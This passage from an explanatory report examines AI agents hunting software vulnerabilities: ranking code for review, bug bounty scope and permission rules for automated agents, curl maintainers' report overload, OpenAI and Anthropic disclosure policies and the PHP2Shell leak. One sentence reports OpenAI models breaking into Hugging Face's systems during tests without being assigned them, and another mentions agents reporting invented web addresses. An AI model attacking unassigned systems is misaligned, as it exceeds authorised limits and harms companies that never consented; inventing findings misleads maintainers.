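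Other tests also suggest that finding the right place is a large part of the work. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), most agents did much better at attacking websites once they knew which web addresses were vulnerable. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) gave agents a set of Windows components, their exposed entry points and the class of flaw to look for. With no special tools, Codex found 61 of the 64 vulnerable functions and Claude Code found 49, though neither could produce a working proof.

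A 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system, has become a test case for how much guidance matters. Mythos Preview found the flaw, which lets an attacker take over a machine remotely. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight small, cheap models tested also found it when given only the relevant code. AISLE, which sells its own bug-finding system, takes this as evidence that the model matters less than the system around it.

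The models did much worse with slightly less help. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which makes code scanners, gave models the whole file. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but each time it named a wrong one first. GPT-5.4 named the right function in two attempts and the best open model in one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes the same experiment as a complete failure, presumably because naming a function isn't the same as explaining what is wrong with it.

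Neither AISLE's result nor OpenAI's 92% on its "golden" repositories measures false alarms. A model that flagged all code as vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight.

### Is ranking better than searching everything?

If cheap models can recognise a flaw in code they are shown, a system could show them all the code instead of ranking it first. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a program that does this, and says the program has found new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. The security researcher clearbluejar ran the same program on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two models small enough to run on his own equipment. His write-up, *System Over Model, Tested*, says the models seemed to miss the famous flaw at first and found it on a second run, but listed it among many false alarms. Searching everything avoids the mistake with "fonts", but somebody has to read far more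 reports.

Armillotta and colleagues come closest to a direct test of ranking. They ran the same agents with and without a ranked list of functions on 35 projects, each with a known flaw of the libvirt kind. To make the list, a program discarded functions with no security-related keywords, and a model then ranked the rest by their names and the functions they call, without seeing the other code. This cut 186,859 functions to 6,112 and kept every function with a known flaw.

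| Model | Flaws found without list | Flaws found with list | False alarms without list | False alarms with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 13 | 410 | 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 9 | 240 | 598 |

A flaw counts as found if the agent explained it in at least one of three attempts. The false alarm counts are averages per attempt, and a few of the alarms may be real flaws that nobody knew about. A third agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, found nothing either way.

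With the list, the older model found eight more flaws, and its false alarms stayed at about 82 per flaw. The newer model found only two more, and its false alarms per flaw nearly doubled, from 34 to 66. It also missed two flaws that it had found without the list. Better models may need less help choosing where to look, but the test covered 35 flaws and two versions of one model, so the difference could easily be chance.

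The agents didn't examine every function on the list they were given. When Armillotta and colleagues had Opus 4.7 check all of them, with notes on the surrounding code and the program's purpose, it found 20 of the 35 flaws at a cost of about $27 per flaw, compared with $58 for the agent that explored freely. The best result therefore came from using a ranking to shorten the list and then checking every function that remained. But this method also produced 87 false alarms for each flaw it found. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, that would add more than 14 hours of human work per flaw.

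Ranked suggestions can also make an agent worse. Lu and Chen gave their four agents hints from Revelio, a system that uses cheap models to propose and rank possible flaws before stronger models try to confirm them. With the hints, Codex succeeded in all ten tasks instead of eight and took less than a quarter of the time, though it cost 15% more. OpenCode succeeded in all ten with or without the hints, but cost 18% more with them. EnIGMA stayed at five out of ten, and Cybench fell from five to two. Each agent tried each task only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

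No published experiment from 2026 appears to compare a model's ranking with a random order or a search of every file, using the same agents and budget. Armillotta and colleagues compared their list with the agents' own choices, which are already a kind of ranking. Cost is probably one reason for the gap. *Revelio* (2026) tested its system on 100 projects but generated suspected flaws only for the one file in each known to contain a vulnerability, because the team could not afford to scan every file.

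## How do permission and maintainers' time limit what can be targeted?

An agent can work through every file of FFmpeg because the program's open-source licence lets anyone copy, study and run the code. Crashing the program on the operator's own computer affects nobody else. A bank's website, however, runs on the bank's computers and holds its customers' records. Attacking it could slow the site for everyone or expose private data, so outsiders need the bank's permission to test it.

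The freedom to examine a program doesn't extend to other people's copies of it. XBOW could freely attack its own copy of MapProxy, but it would have needed the owners' permission to attack the public servers running the same vulnerable page.

It is less clear whether closed-source software that anyone can buy may be targeted without permission. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows the company to search such software only with authorisation. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers commercial software, including products OpenAI uses, but doesn't list permission as a condition.

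### What an owner's permission covers

Owners of live services usually give permission through a bug bounty or disclosure programme. HackerOne warns that many anti-hacking laws are broad enough to threaten well-meaning researchers, so it urges owners to add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research as testing done solely to investigate or correct flaws, designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. It does not protect someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw.

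HackerOne now turns this safe harbour on by default for new programmes. It also offers an "AI Research Safe Harbor", which protects people who test AI systems, not people who use AI to test websites. HackerOne notes that adopting either one does not change a programme's scope.

GitHub treats research that follows its fairly generous *Rules of Engagement* as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It also promises not to sue over accidental violations. But GitHub can't make these promises for other companies, and a large website often relies on servers that belong to someone else.

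Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, has a much narrower scope. Its *Bug Bounty & Vulnerability Research Program* covers the services at ui.honeycomb.io and api.honeycomb.io, and excludes the company's main website, its documentation and a third site. Honeycomb also forbids using automated tools in a way that generates excessive traffic, and may block or expel anyone who does. An agent would comply if it sent a few careful requests, but might not if it made hundreds of attempts at once.

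Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* describes HackerOne's additional rules for AI agents. Agents must follow each programme's policy. A human expert must confirm every finding before submission, so reporting can't be fully autonomous even if the search is. The operator is responsible for what the agent does.

The owners' own rules on automation vary a lot. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) sorted the policies of 590 programmes:

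| Policy on automated tools | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bans them | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discourages or restricts them | 198 | 33.6% |
| Doesn't mention them | 259 | 43.9% |
| Expressly allows them, within a rate limit | 2 | 0.3% |

These counts are approximate because pwnkit, which makes an attack-testing agent, used a script that looked for words such as "scanner" near words such as "prohibited". Such a script can easily mistake a limit on traffic for a ban. pwnkit also argues that automated testing isn't permitted just because a policy doesn't mention it. HackerOne doesn't go that far in its rules for agents. It asks operators to obey the published policy, and automated testing doesn't break a policy that doesn't mention it. Prins has urged owners who restrict automated testing to judge the quality of the findings instead.

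pwnkit also describes a stricter HackerOne code of conduct from 11 May 2026. A first misuse of AI, such as reporting an invented web address, would bring a final warning, a second a year's suspension and a third a permanent ban. The page is dated five days before the change it describes, so these details need confirming.

### Why a system must read the rules before it attacks

A system that picks live targets can easily add a forbidden one to its list. If a system treated all of honeycomb.io as permitted and added every subdomain, as XBOW did with permitted domains, it would include three sites that Honeycomb excludes by name. It might also find a subdomain that another company runs, which Honeycomb cannot give permission to test.

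The machine-readable part of a policy doesn't always list the permitted targets. pwnkit found that 23 of 292 paying programmes listed no usable targets there, because the owners had described their scope only in prose. A script that reads only the machine-readable part would have to skip those programmes or guess their scope. A language model can read the prose, but if it wrongly marked 0.5% of 200,000 sites as permitted, the system would have 1,000 forbidden sites in its queue.

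Misreading a programme's scope can do more harm than misrating a file in FFmpeg, which wastes an agent run. The system can end up attacking a company that never agreed to it, or be expelled, as XBOW was from a programme that barred automatic scanners. pwnkit compares the addresses in a report with the programme's scope before submission. This keeps an out-of-scope report from reaching the owner but comes too late to stop requests the agent has already sent, so a system needs the same check before every attack.

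A correct list of targets doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had assigned them those systems.

### From too many bad reports to too many good ones

Anyone can search open-source code for vulnerabilities without permission, but maintainers have to deal with the results. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. OpenAI heard instead that the main problem was poor reports. Events at curl show how both complaints could be true.

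By January 2026, under 5% of the reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability, down from over 15%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux site. One week began with seven reports in sixteen hours, none of them a vulnerability. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January to remove the incentive to submit worthless reports, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

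In *ignore the slop* (2026), curl's Daniel Stenberg writes that the false reports have been practically gone since spring. Better AI models may be as much the reason as the lack of a bounty. Curl now gets large numbers of accurate reports instead, most with a working demonstration of the problem. In recent months, all of these reports have involved AI to some extent.

An accurate report can take longer to handle than a false one. According to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each takes hours to days to assess, and few include a fix. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, he counted about ten new reports a day, which would take two and a half working days to handle even at two hours each.

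Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July and asked researchers to hold their findings until August, although people could still report ordinary bugs. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers probably wouldn't stop during the pause.

In October, the curl team changed its rules again. Since the 26th, it has asked people, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Reports of high and critical flaws stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but sees no way to avoid it.

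Curl's new process spreads the work of assessing each report among more people but doesn't reduce it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team labels each public report as awaiting assessment and invites anyone to argue about whether it is a vulnerability. Curl has also cut the number of proposed changes a contributor may have open at once to two, after a rise in AI-written changes that contributors didn't always seem to understand.

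The curl team can't simply ignore minor reports. If it refused to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE, the finder could appeal and somebody else would issue one. Some of the maintainers also sell support to companies that expect secure releases. Fixes prompt further searches, because whenever curl announces them, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

Other organisations have tried to take on some of maintainers' work. The PHP Foundation invites maintainers to forward large numbers of poor AI reports to a central security team, which will also give a second opinion in disputes (*A guide for PHP project maintainers*, 2026). In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

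AI companies have also contributed money, but much of their support pays for the use of models rather than for people's work. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, lists up to $100 million in model credits from Anthropic, shared among the project's partners, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can help maintainers write patches, and Zemlin reports that a leading Linux developer found some AI-written patches "pretty good", but credits don't pay for the hours maintainers spend deciding whether to accept a patch.

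### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise maintainers

A finder can reduce maintainers' work by checking reports first and spacing them out. The two companies' policies for reporting flaws they find in other people's software differ mainly in their deadlines:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a report | A security engineer checks every automated finding | A human researcher "generally" confirms it |
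| When details become public | No fixed deadline; usually after the maintainer consents | After 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, or sooner if a fix appears |
| If attackers are using the flaw | OpenAI may publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| If the maintainer doesn't respond | OpenAI may publish or tell a security agency | An outside coordinator gets the report after 15 days, and publication follows at the deadline |
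| Unreviewed findings | The policy doesn't provide for them | Anthropic sends them when maintainers ask, and sometimes when they haven't |

OpenAI's policy protects maintainers from unchecked reports, but requires an engineer's time for each one. OpenAI also judges when a maintainer has been too slow, so maintainers can't tell in advance how long a flaw will stay private. Anthropic sets predictable deadlines and offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress on a fix. It also says it tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings.

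The shorter deadlines could be hard on small teams. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who received five such flaws at once and fixed them one at a time, at two weeks each, would finish in 70 days, within the current limit of 90. Under the new limit, even with the extension, the maintainer would have 44 days, enough to fix only three. The two-week average also excludes flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so the typical wait may be longer.

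The word "generally" in Anthropic's policy also allows many exceptions. By November, 63% of its reports had gone to maintainers without the outside firms' check. In May, Anthropic had said it sometimes sent such reports at maintainers' request. The dashboard now lists requests as only one of the reasons and doesn't explain the others. Maintainers who haven't asked for raw findings therefore can't rely on the policy to stop Anthropic from sending them.

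A project's reporting rules can also conflict with those of the finder. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default, while curl now wants most flaws reported on one. OpenAI says it will generally follow the recipient's procedure, so curl's rule should apply. But a system that reports to hundreds of projects has to read each project's instructions, much as a system that attacks websites has to read each site's scope.

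### What happened when word of the PHP flaws leaked

Private reporting depends on everyone involved keeping quiet until a fix is ready. In October 2026, that failed for PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites.

In August 2026, researchers using AI models found a practical way to attack a known weakness in PHP, along with a second critical flaw. Either could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. PHP's developers had known about the first weakness since 2024 but couldn't work out how anyone would attack it, according to ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. They also disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

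The researchers and developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Details and a working attack leaked on the 20th, so PHP released the fixes a day early, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* reports that many organisations took services offline as a precaution without waiting for the fixes, including Japan's finance ministry, the port of Rotterdam and the foundation behind Wikipedia.

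*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes figures from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by that evening. These figures count attempts rather than break-ins, but they show how quickly attackers react and that the announcement set off most of the attacks. A planned release would probably have done the same, but hosting companies could have had protections ready.

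Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames a researcher who published a working attack before the fix, and security companies that raced to be first with the news. This explains the public leak better than it explains the attempted attack that Amazon detected three days earlier, on 17 October. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone may have passed on the details, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, as two security companies had. A shorter wait would have left less time for a leak, but discretion would not have stopped an attacker from finding the flaw independently.

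### Should a system prefer software that someone can repair?

A report protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix, which is a good reason to choose targets partly by whether people are available to repair them. Suppose program A has a million users and one exhausted maintainer who fixes 5% of reported flaws, while program B has 100,000 users and a team that fixes 80%. If the flaws are equally serious and everyone installs the fixes, a report about A protects 50,000 users on average and a report about B protects 80,000, even though a ranking by popularity alone would put A first.

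The usual objection to a rule that favours well-staffed projects is that attackers won't wait until maintainers have time. They have every reason to search understaffed projects, where flaws will stay open longer. Other people do seem to be finding similar flaws quickly. During the ten days of OpenAI's Linux scan, other contributors fixed more than 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind and publicly discussed about 300 more, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). PHP is a better example of the problem, because such a rule would have ranked it low even though most of the web uses it.

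The case for reporting flaws is much weaker when they are minor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says that many of the new reports to curl depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Attackers gain little from such flaws, and each report takes hours that the team could have spent on something serious. Curl's decision to discuss minor flaws in public while keeping severe ones private reflects this difference.

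Nobody can tell how severe a program's flaws are before searching it, so maintainers' capacity for repairs is a better basis for deciding what to report and how fast than for deciding which programs to ignore. Anthropic says it already does some of this by contacting maintainers according to the severity of the findings and the number of reports they already have. Holding back the other findings is risky, because a list of unreported flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it. A searcher that expects to find far more flaws than a project can handle should help with repairs or search later.

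Helping maintainers fix bugs can also change which target is best. If someone paid an engineer to work on program A and its repair rate rose from 5% to 50%, each report would protect an average of 500,000 users instead of 50,000, making program A the better target by a wide margin. Trail of Bits' engineers offer this kind of help in Patch the Planet, though for a limited number of projects.

Repairing a flaw also depends on the people who distribute the fix. An Anthropic researcher reported a Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. Hackaday reports that at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of machines, still listed their versions as vulnerable, and that a security researcher had seen scans that seemed to be looking for servers with the flaw. The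 delay may last much longer for PHP, because 73% of installations ran versions that no longer get regular support, according to Tom's Hardware. The developers made special fixes for some of these old versions, but anyone on PHP 7.3 or earlier has to upgrade to a newer version.
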